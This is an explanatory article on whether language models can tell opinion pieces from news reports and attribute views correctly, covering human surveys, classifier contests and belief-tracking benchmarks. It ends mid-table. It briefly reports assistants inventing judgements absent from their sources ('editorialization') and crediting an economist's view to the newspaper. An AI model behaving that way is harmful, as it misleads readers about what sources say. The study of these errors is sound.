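# Whether language models distinguish editorial opinion from factual reporting in their sources

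## What counts as opinion and what counts as reporting?

Newspapers and news websites publish both news reports and opinion pieces. A news report is meant to describe what happened, and it attributes the views it contains to named people or bodies. An opinion piece argues for a view, which is the publication's own in an editorial and the writer's in a column or op-ed. Language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn to write from huge collections of text that include both kinds of article, and the assistants often search the web for more before they answer a question about the news. Readers who don't open the articles behind an answer depend on the assistant to tell them whether a claim came from an editorial or from someone a reporter interviewed.

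### Genre, subjectivity and attribution

The word "opinion" can apply to a document, to a sentence or to the link between a view and the person who holds it.

A document's genre is the kind of text it is as a whole, such as report, opinion piece, analysis or satire. *Classifying news versus opinions in newspapers* (2017) sorts whole articles by computer, putting editorials, commentary and letters to the editor in one class and reports in the other. A sentence is subjective if it expresses its author's own judgement or feeling. Attribution means saying whose claim or view a statement is.

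Both editorials and news reports often mix fact with opinion. An editorial against a tariff will normally give the rate and the date it took effect, and those sentences are not subjective. A report on the same tariff may consist mostly of other people's judgements. Writing Commons' *News vs. Opinion*, a guide for students, allows a report to include opinions under a phrase like "According to Mr. Smith", so long as the writer's own views stay out. A model may therefore correctly label an article as an editorial and still misidentify which of its sentences are judgements, or identify a judgement and attribute it to the wrong person.

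Suppose a government uses a formula to set the tariff on each country's goods, and the sentence "the tariff formula is flawed" appears in three places.

| Where the words appear | Genre of the source | Whose view it is | What a faithful answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a newspaper's editorial | Opinion piece | The newspaper's | Credits the judgement to the newspaper's editorial |
| In a report, inside a quotation from an economist | News report | The economist's | Names the economist, and cites the newspaper only as the place where the quotation appeared |
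| In an assistant's answer, with a link to a report that contains no such judgement | News report | Nobody's in the source | Leaves the judgement out |

The wording is identical in each case, so no test of the sentence alone can tell the cases apart. Genre helps identify the editorial's judgement as opinion, but it can mislead when a news report quotes the economist. A model that treats everything in a report as established will present one person's verdict as a finding, and one that writes "the newspaper called the formula flawed" attributes to the paper a position it never took. The public broadcasters that have audited these products call it editorialization when the assistant makes up the judgement itself.

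Editorials also quote people, including people they disagree with. If the editorial quotes a minister who thinks the formula is sound in order to disagree with him, a model that attributes every statement in an opinion piece to the newspaper will wrongly report that the newspaper thinks the formula is sound.

### How newspapers mark the difference

Print newspapers identify opinion in large part by where they place it. According to News & Press' *Opinion, news or editorial?*, opinion columns appear at the back of the first section, and editorials are typically on the left-hand side of one of its last pages. Regular readers know their paper's layout. They can also look at the byline: an editorial usually has none, because it gives the institution's view, while a column carries its writer's name and often a portrait.

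News websites distinguish opinion from reporting through a label above the headline, the section name and the web address. For example, the News Literacy Project's *News Literacy in America* (2024) used as test material an op-ed from The Sun Chronicle, a Massachusetts newspaper, on whether Taylor Swift might sway the 2024 presidential election. The op-ed's headline includes the word "Commentary", and its web address contains "opinion" and "columns". Some publishers also record the article type in the page's code, where software can read it.

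Lin, Welbers and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Discrete Genres*, use the term "pre-signals" for marks that let readers recognise a genre without studying the text. On social media, they write, these signals weaken or disappear, so readers have to infer the genre from other cues, such as style. But style is a poor substitute, and in Nieman Reports' *Opinion Pieces (Including This One) Are Ruining the Internet*, a writer who taught and edited journalism for years disputes the idea that tone alone is enough to identify an opinion piece.

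Publishers have also applied labels inconsistently. For *Reporters' Lab study finds poor labeling on news sites* (Iannucci and Adair, 2017), students at Duke University collected 25 articles from each of 49 American news organisations. Only 20 of the organisations labelled the type of any article, and 16 of those did so only in the opinion section. The other 29 often named the section, such as sports, which gives an article's subject but not its type. NewsLab describes outlets that now print "opinion" in bold at the top of the page or in the headline, but better opinion labels do not make every unlabelled page news. At The Washington Post, the absence of a label was supposed to mean that an article was news, as the study's account on Poynter (2017) explained, but on a site that labels nothing, it gives no information about the article's type. A reader or program therefore has to know a site's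 labelling rules before drawing any conclusion from a missing label.

Some articles are hard to label under any rules. Writing Commons classifies "news analysis" as news, but analysts interpret events, and interpretation can be hard to separate from judgement. An interview has the format of reporting, but nearly every sentence in it may be one person's view, often with no "she said" after the first few lines. Lin and colleagues conclude that mixed genres are normal and propose placing news items on continuous scales, one of them running from factual to opinionated, instead of in separate categories. A model's score on a two-way choice between report and opinion therefore depends partly on how someone decided to classify analysis.

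### How well people do

People are not very good at distinguishing opinion from reporting, and they are partly aware of it. In the American Press Institute's *Confusion about what's news and what's opinion is a big problem*, just over half of Americans said they find it easy to tell news from opinion in the news media in general, and 43% said the same of online-only news or social media.

The News Literacy Project tested the skill at the document level. It showed 1,110 Americans aged 13 to 18 a screenshot of the top of the Taylor Swift op-ed and asked whether it was news, opinion, advertising or entertainment. The word "Commentary" was clearly visible, and 52% chose opinion. Most of the others chose entertainment (34%), perhaps partly because the op-ed was about Taylor Swift. Only 12% chose news.

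Readers often overlook story labels. Nieman Reports cites research at the University of Texas at Austin in which 13% of people noticed an "opinion" tag. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) describes two online experiments in which labels attracted little attention, although people remembered a label better when it explained the type of story.

The best-known test of single sentences is Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018). Pew gave 5,035 US adults five factual statements, five opinion statements and two borderline ones. A statement counted as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was accurate, and as opinion if it rested on the speaker's values and beliefs. For example, Pew classed "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual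 and "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient" as opinion. One borderline statement was "Voter fraud across the U.S. has undermined the results of our elections", since people can disagree about what counts as undermining a result.

Most respondents got at least three of the five right in each set, which random guessing would achieve half the time. Roughly a quarter got most or all of a set wrong. Answers differed by party. Among Democrats, 89% classed the Obama statement as factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to mistake for factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy (37%, compared with 17% of Republicans). Pew attached the names of news outlets to some statements in a separate set, but the names made no difference to how members of either party classified the opinions.

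Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, reused Pew's ten clear-cut items and added two of their own in a 2019 survey of 2,500 people. The average score on all twelve was 59.9%. On the ten shared items it was 64.6%, against 69.3% in Pew's sample. They report that 45.7% of respondents did no better than chance, with six or fewer right answers. Blind guessing would put about 61% of people in that group, so the sample as a whole did better than guessing, though not by much. The hardest item by far was "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old", a false statement of fact that only 26% classed as a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people call a false claim an opinion because they think others are "entitled" to it.

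Some of the partisan pattern may come from respondents using the fact-or-opinion question to express disagreement. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair (2025) ran four survey experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. They let some respondents say whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate before asking whether it was fact or opinion. These respondents showed smaller partisan gaps. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers inflate the gaps by about 50–60% in the United States and 30% in Israel. Accuracy did not significantly improve, because some of the insincere answers had been correct by luck.

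The human benchmark is therefore low. A model that misclassified a quarter of Pew's statements would still outperform the average respondent.

### The dispute over the line itself

All these scores depend on the answer key being right, and some critics think no such key can exist. Firey (2018), in Econlib's *Hopefully you can't separate facts from opinions…*, went through Pew's items one by one. Pew classifies the claim that illegal immigrants are "a very big problem" as opinion, yet researchers argue for and against it with data on crime, labour markets and public budgets. Pew classifies the claim that the Islamic State lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017 as fact, yet someone has to judge what is significant. Firey quotes the logician Harlan Miller, who compared sorting statements into fact and opinion with sorting objects into green and plastic, since many objects are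 both and many are neither.

Mettler and Mondak answer that Firey confuses facts with statements of fact, which can be false, though they concede that the Islamic State item was, in retrospect, borderline. Their answer doesn't refute his point about evidence, but that point can be answered too. Data can show how immigration affects wages but can't settle how large an effect has to be to make a "very big problem", and Pew's category of opinion covers that judgment.

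The philosopher John Corvino examines the usual definitions more thoroughly in *The Fact/Opinion Distinction*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, and rejects each one. He argues that facts can't be defined as true statements, because people also present opinions as true and factual claims can turn out to be false. Nor can they be defined as uncontroversial statements, because the earth's motion around the sun would then have been an opinion in the Middle Ages. Defining them as provable statements also fails, because a proof that convinces one person may not convince another. Corvino thinks people conflate several other distinctions when they contrast fact with opinion: belief and reality, subjective and objective, and describing the world and evaluating it. He suggests calling a statement factual if its content is objective and well supported by the available evidence, and calling it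 opinion otherwise, but he would rather give up the distinction.

Under Corvino's definition, "the tariff formula is flawed" can change from opinion to fact while its wording stays the same. If the economist means that the formula contains an arithmetical mistake, and then demonstrates the mistake, the sentence becomes a fact. A calculation would not so easily make it a fact if "flawed" in the editorial means unfair to poor countries.

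Who made the claim does not change in either case. Corvino discusses the philosopher Perry Weddle's test, based on the idea that one can always ask "Whose opinion is it?" but never "Whose fact is it?" He rejects it as a way of sorting statements, because statements of fact have speakers too. That helps when checking an assistant's answer, because a checker who cannot decide whether "flawed" expresses a fact or a judgement can still open the article and see whether the word is the newspaper's, the economist's or nobody's.

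Attribution does not fully settle the dispute, because an assistant still has to choose which statements to attribute. "According to the newspaper, the tariff took effect in April" makes a plain event sound contested, and an answer that attributed every clause would be unreadable. Reporters can also be vague about who holds a view ("critics say") or let a judgement slip into their own wording. In those cases, a checker can confirm only that the answer matches the source, including its vagueness.

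### How an assistant reaches an answer

An editorial on tariffs passes through several stages before its claims reach someone who asks a language model about tariffs, and the signs that those claims are opinion can be lost at any stage.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across many web pages, books and other writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The initial text may include editorials, with or without the labels that mark them as opinion. The model mostly retains statistical patterns, so it can later reproduce a claim without any record of where the claim came from.

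For recent events, the assistant usually also searches for documents and answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software extracts the text from some of the pages found and discards menus, advertisements and layout. This can also remove the word "Opinion" above a headline. If the software then splits the text into passages, a passage from the middle of an editorial may contain neither the label nor the byline.

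Finally, the model receives the question with the extracted text and generates an answer, often with links to the pages. It can keep the economist's name, drop it or add its own verdict. If the answer presents the editorial's view as fact, the error may be the model's, or the model may never have received the opinion label. To find out which, researchers have to control what text the model receives.

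### How researchers score a classifier

In the most controlled experiment, a model sorts a given set of articles into reports and opinion pieces, without searching for any itself. Its accuracy, the share of articles it sorts correctly, can greatly overstate how well it tells the two apart. If 90 of 100 articles are reports and 10 are opinion pieces, a program that always answers "report" is 90% accurate even though it identifies none of the opinion pieces.

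Researchers therefore use two other quantities, which they calculate for each class. Precision for opinion is the share of the articles the model called opinion that really are opinion. Recall for opinion is the share of the real opinion pieces that the model found. The F1 score combines the two, and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, giving a rare class as much weight as a common one. It ranges from 0 to 1.

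A better program might label 12 of the 100 articles as opinion, 8 of them correctly. Its precision for opinion is 8/12, or 0.67, and its recall is 8/10, or 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.73. Its F1 for reports is 0.97, so its macro-F1 is 0.85. The program that always answers "report" has an F1 of 0.95 for reports and 0 for opinion, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. The better program's accuracy is 94%, only four points above the other's 90%.

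## Can a model classify a text as opinion or reporting when asked?

A language model can usually tell an opinion piece from a news report when asked directly. Small models trained for the task correctly label more than nine in ten new articles from publishers in their training data. They do worse on unfamiliar publishers and topics. Both small and large models are less accurate on single sentences than on whole articles.

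### Whole articles

Older classifiers mostly count features of a text and predict its genre from those measurements. *Classifying news versus opinions in newspapers*, a 2017 study of American newspapers, used 28 linguistic features of each article, including the complexity of its vocabulary and the number of figures in it, according to *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024). Counting is attractive because it largely ignores an article's subject. For example, an exclamation mark can hint at opinion in an article about football or taxes.

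Alhindi, Muresan and Preotiuc-Pietro (2020) looked instead at an article's argument structure. According to Lin and colleagues, one model labelled each sentence as a claim, a premise (such as a statistic, an anecdote or testimony) or neither, and a second model used those labels to classify the whole document. This could help identify an editorial written in a dry tone, because its sentences still form an argument.

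Bogaert and colleagues compared a feature-based classifier with CamemBERT, a French language model that is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned CamemBERT by training it further on 8,000 labelled articles from the website of the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF. Half were opinion pieces and half were news reports on similar subjects, so guessing would get about 50% right. The feature-based classifier used 19 measurements, such as the proportions of adjectives, quotation marks, numbers and negations, and labelled 88.9% of the test articles correctly. CamemBERT labelled 96.6% correctly. The researchers trained it 200 times, changing only the random choices made during training, and the worst version scored 93.1%.

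Few real collections are half opinion, and the one used in SemEval-2023 Task 3, a contest for research teams, was mostly opinion. Teams had to label online articles in nine languages as opinion, objective reporting or satire. They received training articles in six of the languages, while Spanish, Greek and Georgian appeared only in the test. Wu, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, put reporting at 18% of the training articles and satire at less than 6%, which leaves about 76% for opinion. Koreeda, Yokote and colleagues (2023), in *Hitachi at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, describe the articles as ones that might be spreading false or misleading information, on subjects such as COVID-19, migration and the build-up to the war in Ukraine. That may be why so few of them were reporting.

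On a collection like this, a program that always answered "opinion" would be 76% accurate. Its precision for opinion would be 0.76 and its recall would be 1, so for that class:

F1 = 2 × 0.76 × 1 / (0.76 + 1) = 0.86

Its F1 for reporting and for satire would be 0, so its macro-F1 would be about 0.29.

Models trained on skewed data tend to adopt this strategy. To prevent that, Jiang (2023) used class weights in *Team QUST at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, which make mistakes on rare classes count more during training. The weight of a class is n / (c × m), where n is the number of training articles, c is the number of classes and m is the number of articles in that class. With the shares above, a mistake on a satirical article counts about 13 times as much as a mistake on an opinion piece. Without the weights, the model's macro-F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.37, and it labelled most articles as opinion.

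The organisers ranked the teams by macro-F1. The table gives the winning score for each language with training articles, and one ranked entry for each other language.

| Language | Training articles supplied? | Macro-F1 | Place and team |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Yes | 0.84 | 1st, UMUTeam |
| German | Yes | 0.82 | Joint 1st, UMUTeam and SheffieldVeraAI |
| Polish | Yes | 0.79 | 1st, FTD |
| English | Yes | 0.78 | 1st, MELODI |
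| Italian | Yes | 0.77 | 1st, Hitachi |
| Russian | Yes | 0.75 | 1st, Hitachi |
| Georgian | No | 0.96 | 2nd, SheffieldVeraAI |
| Greek | No | 0.69 | 6th, SheffieldVeraAI |
| Spanish | No | 0.55 | 2nd, QUST |

These scores are not directly comparable with CamemBERT's 96.6%, which is accuracy on two balanced classes. The winning system for Polish labelled 94% of articles correctly but had a macro-F1 of only 0.79. The English training set was especially skewed, with 382 opinion pieces among 433 articles, and the runner-up in English scored 0.62, far behind the winner. Wu and colleagues suspect that the Georgian test set contained no satire, the class on which their system did worst, which may explain the high scores for that language.

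The Hitachi, Sheffield and QUST teams all fine-tuned models that are much smaller than those behind today's assistants. Some researchers now prompt a large general-purpose model with a short instruction instead. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes prompting DeepSeek-V3.2, a large Chinese model, to sort articles into hard news, entertainment gossip, opinion and promotional material. The researchers used the answers to assemble sets of articles for a different experiment, which shows some confidence in the model but does not measure how often it is right. The wording of the prompt could also affect the results, because it defines opinion partly by "passionate critique", a poor description of an editorial that calmly works through the faults of a tariff formula.

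### Single sentences

Editorials and reports both mix fact with opinion, so one label for a whole article is often too coarse. The best-known test of single sentences is the subjectivity task that ran from 2023 to 2025 at CheckThat!, an annual contest for research teams. Systems receive one sentence from a news article and label it subjective or objective.

In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) turned the annotation guidelines into a prompt for language models. The prompt uses "objective" in an unusual sense. A sentence that presents factual information is objective even if the information is debatable or controversial. A sentence that only reports what someone else said is also objective, however opinionated the speaker, because the task concerns the views of the article's author. The author's speculation counts as subjective, as do intensifiers such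 as "so damaged".

Under these rules, "The tariff formula is flawed" is subjective in an editorial, but "The tariff formula is flawed, the economist said" is objective. The label "objective" therefore means that the article's author has not expressed a judgement in that sentence, not that an assistant can repeat the content as fact.

Elbouanani and colleagues report these macro-F1 scores for 2025. The last column shows their system, which combined the answers of four prompted language models and one small fine-tuned model. The baselines are reference scores for the contest.

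| Language | Training sentences supplied? | Baseline | Winning score | CEA-LIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Romanian | No | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Italian | Yes | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| English | Yes | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Polish | No | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Arabic | Yes | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | No | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Greek | No | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

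CEA-LIST won in Arabic and Polish. It missed first place in Italian by 0.003, equivalent to about one sentence in the test set of 299. The winner of a separate track that mixed several languages scored 0.755.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Before 2025, small fine-tuned models dominated the CheckThat! task. Heil and Bang (2025) report in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* that the two earlier winners in English both fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small English model. One of them used a large language model only to write extra training sentences.

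The 2025 experiments put prompted models on at least an equal footing, provided that the prompt explains the task. Elbouanani and colleagues tried several approaches on English development data:

| Approach | Macro-F1 | Precision for subjective | Recall for subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one-line prompt | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, annotation rules | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
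| GPT-4o-mini, rules and six examples | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Five models voting | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

With the one-line prompt, GPT-4o-mini labeled far too many sentences subjective, and about two thirds of those labels were wrong. The rules and examples raised its macro-F1 by 0.22. Some of that gain may come from recognizing opinion better, but some must come from being told how this contest defines it. Asking an assistant whether a sentence is opinion, without defining opinion, is like using the one-line prompt.

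More elaborate methods added little. Elbouanani and colleagues had one model argue that a sentence was subjective, another argue that it was objective, and a third judge between them. This scored 0.77, hardly better than the rules with six examples. They also tried choosing examples that resembled the sentence being classified, but with GPT-4o-mini this worked worse than choosing them at random.

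Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025), in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, reported a similar result. Their simplest prompt, which gave OpenAI's o3-mini a list of 14 rules and no examples, ranked first in Italian. In another method, GPT-4.1-mini explained why a sentence might be subjective, then why it might be objective, and chose the better explanation. The two methods disagreed about a sentence saying that someone called Blanco had "established himself" early on by working for a production company. The rule-based prompt labelled it objective because it describes a career. The comparison of explanations labelled it subjective because people disagree about what counts as being established. The second label is defensible, but a model asked why a sentence might be subjective will nearly always produce reasons, and the rule-based prompt was more robust overall.

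The same rule-based prompt scored only 0.72 in English, where the winner had 0.81, so its success in Italian doesn't show that prompting is always better. But fine-tuned models often score lower on new data. Heil and Bang's version of RoBERTa-base went from 0.75 on the validation set, which developers use to choose between models, to 0.65 on the test set. The model they entered in the contest, which had already learned to recognise emotions in text, fell from 0.77 to 0.68 and placed 16th of 24. Part of these drops may come from a different mix of classes in the test set, since slightly more than half of the validation sentences were subjective. Another of their models, ModernBERT-large, identified none of the subjective sentences in the test set, yet its F1 for objective sentences was 0.84.

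All the large models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well do better, but any inconsistencies in the labels will limit how high they can score.

### Whether classifiers learn the outlet or the topic

A classifier can score well on familiar articles by recognising something other than opinion. For example, if a newspaper credits a news agency in its reports but never in its columns, a classifier could do well on that newspaper by looking for the agency's name, but fail on a newspaper that doesn't follow this practice.

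Bogaert and colleagues tested the models they had trained on RTBF articles on 1,000 articles from Le Soir, a Belgian daily. The best CamemBERT model still did well, but its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 90.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate. The feature-based classifier fell from 88.9% to 76.8%, although its features were meant to capture general signs of subjectivity.

They also examined which words most influenced CamemBERT's decisions. The list for news included days of the week, "selon" ("according to"), many verbs for reporting speech and the news agency name AFP. The list for opinion included "désastre" ("disaster"), "pire" ("worse"), "certes" ("of course") and the exclamation mark. Most of the listed items make sense as signs of genre, but some seem to reflect the particular articles collected. The researchers single out "parking" for news and "flamandes" ("Flemish") for opinion.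 They used the more general patterns to add nine measurements to the feature-based classifier, which raised its accuracy on Le Soir to 80.6%.

Lists of the words a model appears to rely on should be read with caution. Bogaert and colleagues compared the word weights from equally accurate versions of CamemBERT and found only weak correlations, around 0.15 for one text and 0.4 for another. Two versions could agree that an article was news but appear to rely on different words. The researchers leave open whether the versions work differently or the method for calculating the weights doesn't reflect how they work.

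Training data can also teach a model to recognise outlets. To balance the English articles in SemEval, Koreeda and colleagues added 225 articles from an existing collection, 75 for each class. The reporting came from outlets such as the BBC and The Wall Street Journal, while the articles labelled opinion came from sites such as InfoWars, which is known for conspiracy theories. A model trained on these articles could learn to tell reputable outlets from disreputable ones rather than opinion from reporting. The Wall Street Journal also publishes many editorials, and a false story on a conspiracy site may be written like a news report. The added articles raised the team's scores on English development data, but its final entry came seventh in English, with a score of 0.55.

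Topic can mislead large models as well. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, tested whether six models could tell apart pairs of genres, drawn from six genres of web text that included news, argument and reviews. Each model received five examples and then classified other texts, all on one topic, such as sport. The researchers varied whether the examples shared that topic. The two genres appeared in equal numbers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

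| Model | Examples on the same topic | Examples on other topics | Other topics, with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 82.0% |

GPT-4o did best when the topics matched and worst of these three when they didn't. Telling it to classify by genre raised its accuracy by only about one point, to 70.0%. More detailed instructions told the models to consider tone, purpose, sentence structure and the use of the first person, and to ignore the topic. These instructions recovered a third of the accuracy that GPT-4o lost when the topics didn't match, and almost three quarters of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost.

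The experiment doesn't show how well these models recognise opinion pieces, because most of the pairs did not contrast news with argument. The researchers also deliberately left out descriptions of the genres, so the models had to infer the classes from the examples. Asking a model directly whether an article is an opinion piece gives it more information. The choice of examples also matters in practice, because if all the editorials in a prompt are about tariffs, the model may classify articles by whether they discuss tariffs.

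Changing the language is even riskier. In SemEval, the Sheffield team scored 0.82 in German but 0.44 in Spanish, for which it had no training articles. Koreeda and colleagues found that training on several languages at once helped less with identifying genre than with detecting how an article frames its subject. They suspect that framing depends largely on vocabulary, which multilingual models handle well, while genre depends on conventions that differ between languages. After the contest, Wu and colleagues raised their French score by more than 6 points by translating the articles into Russian and using the version of their model that did best in Russian. Translation also improved their results in Spanish and Greek.

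A lack of training data does not explain every low score. The CheckThat! organisers supplied no training sentences for Romanian or Greek. The winner in Romanian still did about as well as the winners in English and Italian, while the winner in Greek reached only 0.51.

An assistant that searches the web will encounter publishers, topics and languages that no developer anticipated. CamemBERT's 90.5% on Le Soir is therefore a better guide than its 96.6% on RTBF to how such a classifier would perform, although Le Soir still shares RTBF's country and language.

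### How far annotators agree

Human annotators supply the labels for most of these tests, and they often disagree. Wu and colleagues report that, according to the SemEval annotation instructions, people find it difficult to separate opinion from reporting and satire. The label depends heavily on whether an article balances the opinionated speech it quotes. Under the same instructions, a single opinionated sentence, often at the end, could make a whole article count as opinion. Wu and colleagues' model could read only the equivalent of a few hundred words, so they gave it the beginning and end of each long article. A search system that passes on only a passage from the middle would omit a closing sentence that decided the label.

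At CheckThat!, Sahitaj and colleagues examined 20 English sentences that had divided the annotators. Some used politically loaded terms, such as "Lügenpresse" ("lying press"), in otherwise plain statements. Another was "What could possibly go wrong?", which is sarcastic in most contexts but contains no word of judgement. The annotators and the models saw each sentence in isolation, and some of the disagreements might have disappeared if they had seen the surrounding paragraph.

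The Arabic labels had more serious problems. Every system that Elbouanani and colleagues tried during development scored below 0.55, although they had reached 0.84 on the 2023 Arabic data. A sentence calling on other fronts to unite with the Palestinians against "the enemy" was labelled "objective", while an announcement of a live broadcast of the 2022 World Cup opening was labelled "subjective". Translating the sentences into English did not solve the problem, which suggests that the language was not the cause. When a native Arabic speaker among the researchers relabelled a small sample, the score rose to 0.65.

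Elbouanani and colleagues think their system won in Arabic partly because prompted models depend less on the training labels than fine-tuned ones do. That is plausible, but if the test labels are as inconsistent as the ones they inspected, the winning score of 0.69 is weak evidence of how well any system recognises subjectivity in Arabic.

Lin and colleagues had 17 Dutch-speaking ordinary news consumers label about 18,700 sentences from newspapers, blogs, podcasts, television and YouTube as fact, opinion or neither. Three people judged each sentence. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers used the majority label for each sentence and dropped ties. A fine-tuned Dutch model then reached a macro-F1 of 0.79, but it missed 30% of the opinion sentences. It could score that well despite the low agreement because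 the majority labels left out the annotators' disagreements.

Lin and colleagues then used the model to place 1,607 whole items on a scale by the proportion of their sentences it classed as factual. They also placed the items on a scale from informal to formal. The newspaper items were opinion articles, but they and the main television news were mostly factual and formal. Talk shows fell in the middle, and a satirical programme was slightly less factual and less formal than they were. The groups overlapped, as the researchers had expected. An opinion article full of facts fits on these scales, but labelling it as either opinion or fact would leave out its facts or its argument.

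The Dutch labels follow a different rule from the CheckThat! labels. Annotators had to label a sentence "opinion" if it contained anything subjective that a reader could agree or disagree with. Under this rule, "The tariff formula is flawed, the economist said" is an opinion, but under the CheckThat! rule it is objective. Neither label records that the judgement was the economist's.

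## Can a model keep track of who holds an opinion?

To report the economist's judgement faithfully, a model has to write that the economist calls the tariff formula flawed without treating the flaw as fact. Recent models usually manage this when a short sentence names one person and one belief. Models from early 2025 did much worse on sentences from real news articles, although strict scoring explains part of the drop.

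### Verbs and commitment

The verb that introduces a statement affects whether the writer vouches for it. "Know" is a factive verb, meaning it presents what follows as true. "The minister knows that prices have risen" and "The minister doesn't know that prices have risen" both imply that prices have risen. "Believe", "think" and "claim" are non-factive, so they don't indicate whether what follows is true. Reporters rely on non-factive verbs, above all "said". A model that changes "said" to "pointed out" therefore presents a claim as fact when the reporter only attributed it to a source.

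Models respond to some of these differences. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested people and 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Both were more likely to attribute a false belief to a character after "John thinks..." than after an indirect cue such as "John looks in the...". But only 34% of the models were sensitive to what the text implied about a character's knowledge.

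Computational linguists study the same problem in news under the name event factuality. They mark each event in a sentence as true, probably true, probably false, false or unknown, and they do so separately for each source, meaning the author and every person whose view the author reports. FactBank, a collection that Saurí and Pustejovsky published in 2009, follows this scheme. Applied to the sentence "An economist said the minister denied that prices had risen", it gives:

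| Source | "said" | "denied" | "risen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter | True | Unknown | Unknown |
| The economist, according to the reporter | | True | Unknown |
| The minister, according to the economist | | | False |

"True" here means only that the source presents the event as having happened. An assistant that answered "prices have not risen" would be repeating the minister's denial as fact, based only on a secondhand report of it.

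In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) asked seven large models to produce such labels for 280 FactBank sentences. In the better of two set-ups, a small fine-tuned model first found the events, and the large model then identified the sources and assigned the labels. The best F1 score for the author's own commitments was 78.9%, from OpenAI's o1. The best score for the people whose views the author reported was 25.3%, from DeepSeek R1.

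The second score is very low partly because an answer counted only if the source, the event and the label all matched the annotation exactly. FactBank also reduces each source to one word, so "Trurit Inc." becomes "Inc.", and a model that gave a company's name where the annotators had "it" got no credit. Murzaku and Rambow had GPT-4o convert the source names into FactBank's format, which raised R1's score from 17.5% to 25.3%. When GPT-4o could also see the correct source, the score rose only to 27.1%, so naming conventions are not the main problem.

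Of R1's 326 errors on reported views, 123 involved the wrong source. Most often, the model named the author instead of the person who held the view. In an assistant's answer, that mistake would attribute an economist's opinion to the newspaper. Many of the other errors matter less to someone reading the news. For example, R1 missed event nouns such as "acquisition", but that error doesn't credit a view to the wrong person. The score of 25.3% therefore doesn't measure the share of opinions that a model would credit to the right person.

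### Quotations and their speakers

Extracting a direct quotation and matching it to its speaker is easier, because quotation marks show where the speech begins and ends. *Quootstrap* (2018) made use of the many outlets that publish the same quotation in slightly different contexts. Its program started with a single pattern for a quotation and its speaker, collected pairs, then looked for the same quotations elsewhere and learned new patterns from the words around them. Pronouns remained a difficulty, since "she said" doesn't name anyone. *DirectQuote* (Zhang and Liu, 2021) provides news data for training and testing, with 10,279 direct quotations marked in 19,760 paragraphs and each speaker linked to an entry in the Wikidata database.

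Much of the recent work on quotation attribution uses novels. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-3 far outperformed earlier methods on 28 novels, and that its memory of famous books did not explain the improvement. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) reached 94.5% accuracy with a much smaller model that processes many quotations in a long passage together. This model runs more than 1,000 times faster than methods based on large language models.

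If programs can follow the dialogue in a novel, they can probably match most direct quotations in a news report to their speakers. But reporters also paraphrase. An article may introduce an economist once and then set out her argument for three paragraphs without quotation marks, so the reader has to work out where her view ends and the reporter's account resumes.

### Confirming that someone holds a belief

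The most extensive test of whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true is KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation). Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Belief in the Machine*, partly with journalism in mind. They started from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half were facts they had verified in sources such as Britannica, and the other half were false versions with a key detail changed. They inserted each sentence into 13 question templates, one for each task, to produce 13,000 questions.

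In some tasks, the model judges only whether a claim is true, either on its own or after a speaker says they know or believe it. In others, the question is about the belief itself, as in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" Some versions use another person's belief ("Mary believes that X"), and in some the question is whether the person "really" believes it. The hardest tasks nest one person's knowledge inside another's, as in "James knows that Mary knows X". When the question is whether someone holds a belief, the right answer is yes even if X is false.

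The 2024 version covered 15 models, and the version published in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025 covered 24. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives these averages. "Newer" means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and all models released after it.

| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
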